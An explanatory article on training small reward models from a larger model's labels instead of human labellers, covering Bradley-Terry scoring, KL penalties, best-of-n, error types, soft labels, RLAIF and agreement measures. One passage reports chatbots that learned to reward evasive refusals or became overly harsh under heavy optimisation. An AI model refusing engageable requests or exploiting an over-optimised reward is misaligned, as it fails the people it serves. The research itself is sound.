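# Using a large reward model in place of human labellers to train smaller reward models

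## What it means for a large reward model to replace human labellers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. Usually, paid labellers read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their picks. Collecting those picks is slow and expensive, so researchers and developers often use a larger, more capable model to compare the answers and train a smaller reward model on the results. The large model may itself be a reward model, or it may be a general language model prompted to compare answers.

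### From human choices to a trained policy

Reward models are one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique best known through the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model being adjusted is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation (here, a prompt) to an action (here, an answer).

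A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a labeller preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because a quality such as tone has no single correct response for a model to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Labellers now usually compare pairs, but in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, they picked the best of four answers to make better use of the time spent reading each prompt.

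To build the reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a single number. Training then needs a rule that connects those numbers to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.7. The gap is 0.5 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer is 1/1.61, or about 0.62. Under this formula, about 62 labellers in 100 would pick the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

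Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the choice the labeller made. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the labeller picked the answer that scored 1.2, and 0.97 if the labeller picked the other one. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model had given that choice a low probability. This is logistic regression on score differences.

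Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends judging it by its accuracy on comparisons outside the training data, its calibration and the behaviour it produces. The formula also assumes that everyone chooses according to the same hidden scale of quality. Real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this variation can bias the scores.

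### How far optimisation moves the policy

A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, usually ones that the original policy tends to give. If optimisation carries the policy towards very different answers, a high score becomes weaker evidence of quality. Developers therefore track how far the policy has moved, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

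The term π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the optimised policy. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If optimisation removes the worse half of the original policy's answers and doubles the probability of each remaining one, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

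The most common training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy through many small updates. Developers usually have it maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the original policy. The best policy under that objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 1, the probability of the answer that scored 1.2 relative to the answer that scored 0.7 rises by a factor of exp(0.5), about 1.65. A smaller τ makes this factor larger.

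Best-of-n sampling gets higher scores with no further training of the policy. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one. Its divergence from the original policy has a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Each answer can be given a rank u, the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher. Under the original policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for four draws, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. Divergence therefore grows slowly with the number of draws, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

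Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit on the true value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the policy can at most always give the better answer, which puts it log 2 away from the original model. The formula is a close approximation when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is more often true of long, open-ended replies than of answers to yes-or-no questions.

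KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared PPO with best-of-n at the same average reward. Human labellers judged the two policies similar in quality, but PPO had a larger KL divergence from the initial policy.

### Three purposes of the replacement

When a large model replaces human labellers, only the source of the labels has to change. Liu and colleagues express this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI system does. Developers make this change for very different reasons, and a large model that works well for one purpose may work badly for another.

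Some experimenters treat the large model's scores as the truth. Measuring how much a policy really improves under optimisation would otherwise require a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which made the method well known, avoided that expense by using a fixed reward model in place of the labellers. The large model's score is then the gold reward and the small model's score is the proxy reward, and the experimenter can compute both for any answer.

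In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small models with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 labels. Crowdworkers cost about $300 per thousand comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, 300,000 human labels would have cost about $90,000, not including the cost of judging the optimised answers.

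Aouad and colleagues also use the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse, to generate labels from scores. In their noiseless runs, the answer with the higher gold reward always wins. In their noisy runs, they divide the gap in gold reward by a noise scale β, use the formula to convert the result into a probability, and draw the winner at random with that probability. A gap of 0.5 gives the better answer a 62% chance of winning at β = 1 and an 88% chance at β = 0.25. The noise affects only the labels, and the gold reward is still treated as the truth.

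Companies and developers have the more practical aim of getting cheap labels for a real product. *RM-Distiller* (2026), for instance, trains reward models from a general language model, using that model's ability to generate text as well as its judgements. In work of this kind, the large model is a convenient source of labels with no special authority, and the people who use the finished product decide whether the model's judgements were any good.

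*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. Researchers in this field use a model in the human's role. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and used language models as judges to cut costs and speed up the work. They ran nine tasks of 128 questions each, with about five million model calls in all.

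The word "large" can mislead here, because the judge stands in for a person who may be less capable than the system being supervised. Kenton and colleagues therefore mostly chose judges weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) brings this setup closer to training by examining whether a debate helps a weaker judge give a better reward label to a stronger model's answer.

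### Copying error, imitation error and labeller error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer is short and correctly recommends blotting the stain, then using cool water and a mild detergent. The other is a long numbered list that recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. The person wants a clean, undamaged jumper, so the short answer is better for them. The small reward model may still score the long one higher, and the fault can lie in any of three places.

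- **Labeller error** is the difference between what human labellers choose and what people actually want. Here the labellers pick the long answer because it looks thorough and they know little about wool.
- **Imitation error** is the difference between the large model's judgements and those of the human labellers it replaces. The labellers pick the short answer, but the large model favours the long one.
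- **Copying error** is the difference between the small model's judgements and the large model's. The large model favours the short answer, but the small model has picked up from other examples that numbered lists tend to win.

The small model judges a pair of answers wrongly if one or all three of these links flip the verdict, and correctly if none or two do. If, over a set of pairs, the labellers disagree with what people want 15% of the time, the large model disagrees with the labellers 20% of the time, and the small model disagrees with the large one 10% of the time, then the small model is wrong on at most 45% of the pairs. It is usually wrong on fewer, because some errors cancel. For example, if the labellers wrongly favour bleach and the large model favours cool water, their disagreement counts as imitation error even though the large model is right.

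These percentages describe a fixed set of pairs. They are a weaker guide to what happens when a policy is optimised against the small model, because optimisation tends to find the answers that the small model overrates. Liu and colleagues point out that reward models in general can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the answers that optimisation selects.

An experiment that defines the large model as the truth measures only copying error. If the gold model favours a harmful answer and the small model agrees, the experiment counts that as a success. This design suits the study of how copying error grows with optimisation or shrinks with more labels, because the gold reward lets the experimenter measure that error far more precisely than human judgements would. But it is misleading to treat the result as a finding about people. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between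 labels and human intent as the main thing their set-up leaves out. They add that the set-up might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A small model may copy another reward model more accurately than it would copy a group of people, in which case the measured copying error would be too low.

All three errors matter for a product because its users experience only the final result. Going back to human labels would remove imitation error but leave labeller error unchanged. Human labels also cost more, so the developer could afford fewer of them and the small model would copy its source less accurately. A developer who uses the large model for a product is therefore betting that the extra labels will reduce copying error by more than the large model adds in imitation error.

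Imitation error matters most in oversight research, because the model judge has to make the mistakes a person would make. A judge that was always right would be useless for finding out whether debate protects fallible people from bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues scored their judges against questions with known answers, which measures how often the judges were wrong but not whether the same arguments would have misled people. They list studies with human judges as future work. Copying error does not arise in their experiments, because they trained no smaller model on the judges' verdicts.

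Dubois and colleagues found that the demands of research and of a product can conflict. They built a simulator of human labellers from 13 combinations of model and prompt, and reversed a quarter of its verdicts at random to mimic human inconsistency. They compared it with a single GPT-4 prompt that gave much more consistent labels. Heavy optimisation eventually made the policy worse with human labels and with the noisy simulator. This decline never appeared with GPT-4's labels, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer.

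The ranking reversed when the labels were used to train a policy. Crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. They preferred the policy's answers 44% of the time before any optimisation, 43% after training on the noisy simulator's labels, 50% after training on GPT-4's labels and 55% after training on human labels. Results of this kind have margins of roughly 1.7 points, so the noisy labels brought no detectable gain, while GPT-4's labels brought about half the gain that human labels did. The comparison could not reveal labeller error, because crowdworkers supplied both the human training labels and the final verdicts. Dubois and colleagues observed that crowdworkers favoured long answers, and the comparison would have counted that length as quality.

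## Choosing the large model and producing its labels

A developer can get labels from two kinds of large model. A scoring model is a reward model already trained on human choices. A prompted judge is a general language model that receives a written instruction and two answers and picks the better answer.

### Scoring models and prompted judges

A scoring model must be trained on human labels before it can replace human labellers, but after that it takes little compute to produce more labels. It scores each answer once, and those scores are enough to rank every pair. For example, Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers for each prompt, which form 179,700 possible pairs. A scoring model can rank them all with 600 readings, while a prompted judge would need a separate reading for each pair.

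A prompted judge needs a capable model and an instruction, but no human labels. The developer can change what its labels measure by rewriting the instruction, whereas a scoring model would need new human labels. However, each judgement takes longer, especially if the judge writes out its reasoning first, and the order of the two answers can change the verdict.

The two also rest on different assumptions. A scoring model puts all answers on one scale, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A judge that compares pairs can produce this cycle. A small reward model cannot reproduce it, because it also gives each answer a single number, so at least one of the three labels acts as noise. A developer who uses a prompted judge also assumes that the judge applies the instruction roughly as a human labeller would.

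In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared a scoring model with a judge, both based on the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the scoring model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. On pairs kept out of training, it matched the recorded preference about 73% of the time. The judge, which had no extra training, matched it 52% of the time when it answered straight away and 68% when it reasoned first. Its verdict in these tests was the majority of 32 attempts.

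Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on the preference data. On prompts unlike the training data, it beat the scoring model by 10% to 45%, but it beat the untrained judge by only 2% to 6%. This suggests that most of its advantage over the scoring model on these prompts came from working as a judge and little from the training.

An 8-billion-parameter judge is small by current standards, and size matters a great deal for this job. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) lists results on RewardBench, a public test of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A prompted judge with 3 billion parameters picked the better answer 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one with 14 billion and 82% for GPT-4o. A scoring model with 7 billion parameters also reached 82%.

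A scoring model therefore suits controlled experiments, which need a gold reward for every answer, and products whose prompts resemble those people have already labelled. A prompted judge is more practical for a new task that has no labels yet.

### From Constitutional AI to current practice

The AI company Anthropic introduced prompted judges to this kind of training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but took every label for harmlessness from a language model. Each prompt to the judge contained a conversation, two replies marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for A and B as the label. They trained one reward model on 182,831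 of these labels and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favoured the AI labels, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. The people who supplied the human labels had picked the more harmless reply, which was often a refusal to engage. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these older labels probably led the reward model trained on them to reward evasion. They also found that optimising too much against the AI-labelled reward model made the chatbot overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurances to most of its replies.

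Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison at Google, in which only the source of the labels differed. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took pairs that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model, label them again. They then trained reward models from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, some on the human labels and some on the AI labels, and optimised a policy of that same size against each.

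Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

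The labeller's size mattered less than one might expect. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries instead of PaLM 2 L, evaluators still preferred the optimised policy to the starting one 68% of the time. However, the smaller labellers had worse position bias.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the small reward model and having a prompted judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy was training. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller in both cases, evaluators preferred the directly rated policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. This may be partly because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

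Direct rating requires a call to the judge for every answer the policy produces, so Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM model as the judge to limit computation. Zhou and colleagues say that developers still train a separate reward model mainly because of cost and delay. They describe training one on a language model's verdicts as standard practice by 2026, and note that most developers record only which answer the model preferred.

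### Producing the labels

Labelling begins with a set of prompts, ideally similar to those the finished policy will receive. A language model can write many of them. In *Constitutional AI*, a model that had been shown examples wrote 140,335 of the 182,831 prompts used for the harmlessness labels.

The developer then samples at least two answers to each prompt, usually from the policy that training will start from. Bai and colleagues did this so that the reward model would learn from the kind of answers it would score, at least early in the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues instead drew answers from four models to get a wider range of styles and quality. Using several models makes the small reward model less dependent on the patterns of one policy, but fewer of its training pairs resemble the closely matched answers it will score from the policy being trained.

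To get a label from a scoring model, the developer only has to compare two scores. Using a prompted judge also means dealing with position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues ran every pair through the judge in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the computation. If a judge gives an answer a 72% chance of being better when it comes first and 52% when it comes second, the label becomes 62%.

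Putting the answers in random order takes no extra work. Individual labels are still biased by position, but the bias no longer favours any particular kind of answer. If one model's answers always came first, the judge's bias towards first place could teach the small model to prefer that model's style. The labelling prompt in *RM-Distiller* only tells the judge to ignore the order. This is the weakest of these precautions, since nothing checks whether the instruction works.

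Taking the majority of repeated votes makes a judge's verdicts less random, but it also reinforces the judge's consistent mistakes. If a judge picks the better answer in a pair on 60% of attempts, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If it picks the better answer on only 40% of attempts, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead varied the principle from one comparison to the next, and the resulting reward model was more robust than one trained with the same principle throughout.

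Next, the developer may discard doubtful pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested several minimum differences between the judge's ratings of two answers, on a ten-point scale. Accuracy on RewardBench was 79.2% with no minimum, peaked at 80.2% with a minimum of three points, and was 79.9% with four. They suggest that a low minimum lets in bad pairs, while a high one removes subtle comparisons that the small model needs to learn from. Chance could account for some of these small differences in accuracy.

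Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, explain why wrong labels can do disproportionate damage on easy pairs. Training on faulty labels is equivalent to training on correct ones with the wrong weights. The weight on each label is

weight = (probability that the faulty process gives this label) / (probability that people give it)

Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the labelling process reverses 10% of their verdicts at random. The label "B wins" should appear 5% of the time, but it appears 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of the time, which is 2.8 times too often. If 99.9% of people prefer A, the label appears about 100 times as often as it should. Real judges probably distort the labels less than this, because they make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

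Shen and colleagues avoid some of these errors by choosing the label before the second answer exists. They have a language model write one answer, then instruct it to write a better or worse version by changing a list of qualities. The label is correct as long as the model follows the instruction, but the second answer may be unlike anything the policy would write. In their experiments, four different small models predicted preferences more accurately when trained this way than when trained with competing methods. In later tests by Zhou and colleagues, the method lowered RewardBench accuracy from 70.3% with ordinary labelling to 67.3% when GPT-4o supplied the data, but raised it from 71.8% to 75.2% when the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B did.

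Before training, the developer sets aside some prompts together with all their answers, because splitting the data by pair could put the same answer in both training and testing. The small model's accuracy on the large model's labels for these prompts measures only how well it copies the large model. Training the small model is usually the quickest step. Zhou and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter reward model in about three GPU-hours.

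### Hard, sampled and soft labels

The developer must turn the large model's output into a training target, and can do this in three ways. In the earlier example, the large model scored one answer 1.2 and the other 0.7, which gives the first a 62% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Label | Target for this pair | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The first answer wins | As large as possible |
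| Sampled | The first answer wins in about 62 of 100 draws | 0.5, averaged over many draws |
| Soft | 0.62 for the first answer, 0.38 for the second | 0.5 |

Aouad and colleagues used hard labels in their noiseless runs and sampled labels in their noisy ones. A soft label keeps the probability itself, and training then minimises

loss = −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

where q is the large model's probability that the first answer wins and P is the small model's. This loss is lowest when P equals q, so the small model learns to put a gap of 0.5 between the two answers.

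Sampled labels lead to the same result on average, but they are noisier. It would take about 94 draws to estimate the 62% with a standard error of five percentage points, while a soft label gives it directly. Sampled labels are still useful in experiments that imitate human data, which usually contain one verdict per pair.

Hard labels discard the size of the large model's score gap, so a narrow win gets the same label as an overwhelming one. The loss keeps falling as the small model's own gap grows, from 0.47 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If the small model orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss further. In practice the scores stop growing because training ends, or because the small model gets some pairs wrong and larger scores would increase the loss on those pairs.

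The small model's confidence then reflects how well it copies the large model's ordering. Suppose it picks the same winner as the large model on 90% of pairs like the one in the example. It will learn to give the first answer a 90% chance, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. This is a good estimate of how often the large model scores such an answer higher, but a bad estimate of how often a labeller would choose it, which is 62% by the large model's estimate.

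Best-of-n sampling is unaffected, because it uses only the order of the scores. The problem appears when a developer optimises a policy with a KL penalty. With τ = 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the probability of the first answer relative to the second by nine instead of 1.65, so the policy moves much further than the large model's scores justify.

Recalibration corrects the scale after training. The developer divides all the small model's scores by a constant, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out pairs with soft labels or human verdicts. In the example, dividing by 4.4 turns the gap of 2.2 back into 0.5. This keeps the answers in the same order, but one constant cannot recover distinctions that the hard labels erased. If the small model gives a gap of 2.2 to both a narrow win and a clear one, both gaps become 0.5.

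Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were well calibrated. Having the judge write out its reasoning first made the calibration worse, because the reasoning usually settled on one reply and pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. Restricting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and restricting them to 40–60% helped more.

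With the tighter limits, most of the labels must have been almost exactly 40% or 60%, so they carried little more information than hard labels. The improvement probably came from limiting the target gap to log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, which discouraged extreme scores. Averaging the verdicts from several separate arguments would make the soft labels more informative, but would take several times as much compute.

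Soft labels brought smaller gains in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. They converted differences between a judge's ratings into probabilities, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.6% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 71.8% to 72.5% with Qwen3-14B. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so this test would not measure most of the improvement in the small model's confidence. The conversion was also somewhat arbitrary, because a difference of three points out of ten became a probability of 95% whether or not 95% of people would agree.

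*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a related comparison while training small policies directly, without a reward model. The policies learned either a larger model's single best ranking of several answers or its probabilities for all possible rankings. Using the probabilities raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test, from 46.1% to 49.6% for a Gemma model and from 32.7% to 33.6% for a Llama model.

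### Learning more from each comparison

*RM-Distiller* replaces the usual verdict with a margin, the difference between the large model's ratings of two answers. The small model learns to reproduce that difference by minimising

loss = ((r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l))²

Here r is the small model's score, s is the large model's rating out of ten, and w and l mark the winning and losing answers. If the ratings are 8 and 5, the loss is zero when the gap between the small model's scores is exactly 3. A gap of 1 and a gap of 5 both give a loss of 4, so inflating the scores to widen the gap past 3 raises the loss. Because the scores end up on the scale of the ratings, a developer has to recalibrate them before reading them as Bradley-Terry probabilities.

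The large model also rewrites losing answers, changing as little as possible. In one example, an answer wrongly recommends L[0] for getting the last element of a Python list, and the rewrite changes only that code, to L[-1]. The two versions have nearly the same length and style, so the small model has little to learn from except the correction. When the large model rated such similar answers from scratch, it often gave them the same rating, so Zhou and colleagues showed it the original's rating and its own explanation of the fault before it rated the rewrite.

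In a further step, the small model continues training to predict text, using answers the large model wrote, which helps it retain its general knowledge of language while it learns to score. Zhou and colleagues added these steps one at a time to a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from 10,000 prompts, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | GPT-4o as large model | Qwen3-14B as large model |
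|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Margins added | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Rewritten answers added | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Text prediction added | 79.5% | 80.2% |

Margins account for 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained with GPT-4o and 3.9 of the 8.4 gained with Qwen3-14B. The full method adds the rewritten answers to the original training pairs, so some of their benefit may come from having more pairs. The full method helped most when data was scarce. With only 1,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the large model, hard labels gave 50.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the full method reached 76.1%.

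Evidence that the better reward model produces a better policy is weaker. Policies optimised against the better model beat those optimised against the hard-label model on AlpacaEval 2, for example by 16.9% to 14.3% with PPO on one set of prompts. But GPT-4o both produced the training labels and judged the final answers, so the result may partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's preferences. In a separate test on customer service, five human experts rated answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.1 before optimisation, 3.4 with the hard-label reward model and 3.5 with the full method.

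Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, extract far more from each comparison. Their reward models are language models that write a critique of two answers and then name a winner. Developers commonly train such models by rewarding correct verdicts, which gives every part of the critique the same credit or blame. In RM-OPD, the model in training, called the student, writes a critique, and a second model, called the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) at that point. The training signal for each token is

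a = log q − log p

where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47 and the token becomes more likely. A critique of several thousand tokens therefore yields several thousand signals. Because the student wrote the text, the corrections also apply to the mistakes it actually makes.

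Su and colleagues first trained separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, using about 74,000 labelled pairs in total. The student then wrote eight judgements for each pair, and the teacher for that subject assessed them. Critiques of mathematical answers were long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the researchers weighted the three subjects equally. Without this adjustment, average accuracy on 12 test sets fell from 79.5% to 77.6%. Each teacher also received written criteria for its subject, which the student never saw. These criteria raised accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the student's judgements from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens.

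The comparison model started from the same base and trained on the same pairs, but learned all three subjects together from rewards for correct verdicts. Across 16 test sets, RM-OPD raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 75.4% with one base model and from 72.7% to 76.1% with another. The specialist teachers averaged 77.4% and 75.1%, so the student scored below them in the first case and slightly above them in the second.

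The teachers and the student all had 7 billion parameters and shared the same base model, so these gains do not show how well a small model can learn from a larger one. The method also requires a teacher that uses the same tokens as the student and reveals its probability for each one, which rules out many commercial models. Because the student writes about 4,400 tokens to judge one pair, it loses much of the speed and low cost that developers want from a small reward model.

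## Checking the large model against people

To measure imitation error, a developer has people label some of the pairs that the large model has already labelled, then compares the two sets of labels. This takes little work but only shows whether the labels match. A second check, which takes more work, is to train one policy on human labels and another on the large model's labels, then see whether the policies are similar. The two checks sometimes lead to different conclusions.

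### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the large model and a person pick the same answer. It can look impressive when guessing would often succeed. Suppose people mark 90 of 100 answers as harmless. A judge that marks every answer harmless agrees with them 90% of the time and never catches a harmful one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

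Chance agreement is how often two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportions. In the example it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

When the answers in each pair appear in random order, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 65% gives a kappa of 0.30, and 80% gives 0.60. Kappa therefore adds little for pairwise comparisons, but it matters a lot for yes-or-no labels such as "harmful". Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing.

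None of these measures corrects for agreement that comes from a crude rule, such as always picking the longer answer. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, while the simulated labellers matched the majority verdict of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts individual choices and the other majority verdicts, but always picking the longer answer would have come close to matching the simulated labellers' performance. A developer can check for this problem by measuring agreement separately on the pairs where people chose the shorter answer.

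Agreement between labellers also depends on what they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with one another 62% of the time, while those who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. A single overall question leaves each labeller to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, so some of the disagreement is about that weighting.

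### What agreement among people limits

An agreement rate of 65% is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. In the same test by Dubois and colleagues, a crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

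It is tempting to read 63% as the highest score a model could reach, but the real limit depends on how the disagreement is spread. Suppose every pair has an answer that most people prefer, and each labeller picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two labellers agree on 63% of pairs, and the chance that a labeller picks the majority's answer is the same for every pair. That chance is then about 75.5%, so a model that always picked the majority's answer would match an individual labeller on about 75.5% of pairs, more often than another labeller would. If instead all labellers agree on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement is still 63%, but no model can match an individual labeller more than 63% of the time. If labellers all come from one pool, the best possible score against single labels therefore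 lies between 63% and about 76%.

The figure does not limit how well a model can match the majority of a large group, because individual mistakes cancel out when enough people vote. For the same reason, a reward model trained on many inconsistent labels can be more reliable than any one labeller. The Anthropic figure is even less of a limit, since it compares two different groups. If the crowdworkers had agreed perfectly among themselves but used a different standard from the researchers, a model could have matched the crowdworkers every time.

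The labels were also useful despite the low agreement. Crowdworkers preferred replies from the chatbot trained on Anthropic's data to replies by professional writers about 57% of the time, although the company's researchers warned that this might not hold for real-world tasks.

In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulator agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. The simulator could be as good as one crowdworker and still have considerable room to improve. If the chance that a crowdworker picks the answer most people prefer is the same for every pair, 66% agreement implies that this chance is about 74%. A model that always picked that answer would match the three-person majority about 83% of the time.

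### Testing whether a model can take a labeller's place

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a formal test that compares the language model with each human labeller in turn. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test requires every labeller to label the same items, which rarely happens in large crowdsourcing projects.

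*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the people have an alpha of 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, so alpha may fall by 0.07, to 0.23. The model passes if the fall in alpha stays within the limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

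Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, which had the model reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best of five kinds of prompt for each combination, 95 passed, but this figure is somewhat inflated because trying five prompts on the same data gives more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended most on the task, so a pass on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. A model that would pass with 300 items often passed with about 100.

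The test replaces one label per item, while a developer who adopts the large model usually replaces all of them. A mistake that the model makes consistently may do little harm in the test, where two people can outvote the model, but it matters much more when the model provides every label.

### From the large model to the small one

Suppose the large model matches people on 80% of pairs and the small model matches the large one on 90%. If their errors are independent, the small model matches people on 74% of pairs. This includes the 72% where all three agree and the 2% where the large model disagrees with people but the small model disagrees with the large one, which cancels the error.

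0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The small model therefore matches people on 74% of pairs. The calculation is simpler with kappa when the two answers are equally likely to win. Multiplying the two kappas, 0.6 and 0.8, gives 0.48, which corresponds to 74% agreement.

In practice, the small model's disagreements with the large one are seldom independent of the large model's errors. If the large model agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the small model agrees with the large one on 90%, the small model's agreement with people can range from 70% to 90%. It is 70% when the two models differ only on pairs the large model got right. It is 90% when they differ only on pairs the large model got wrong, and the small model then agrees with people more often than the large one does.

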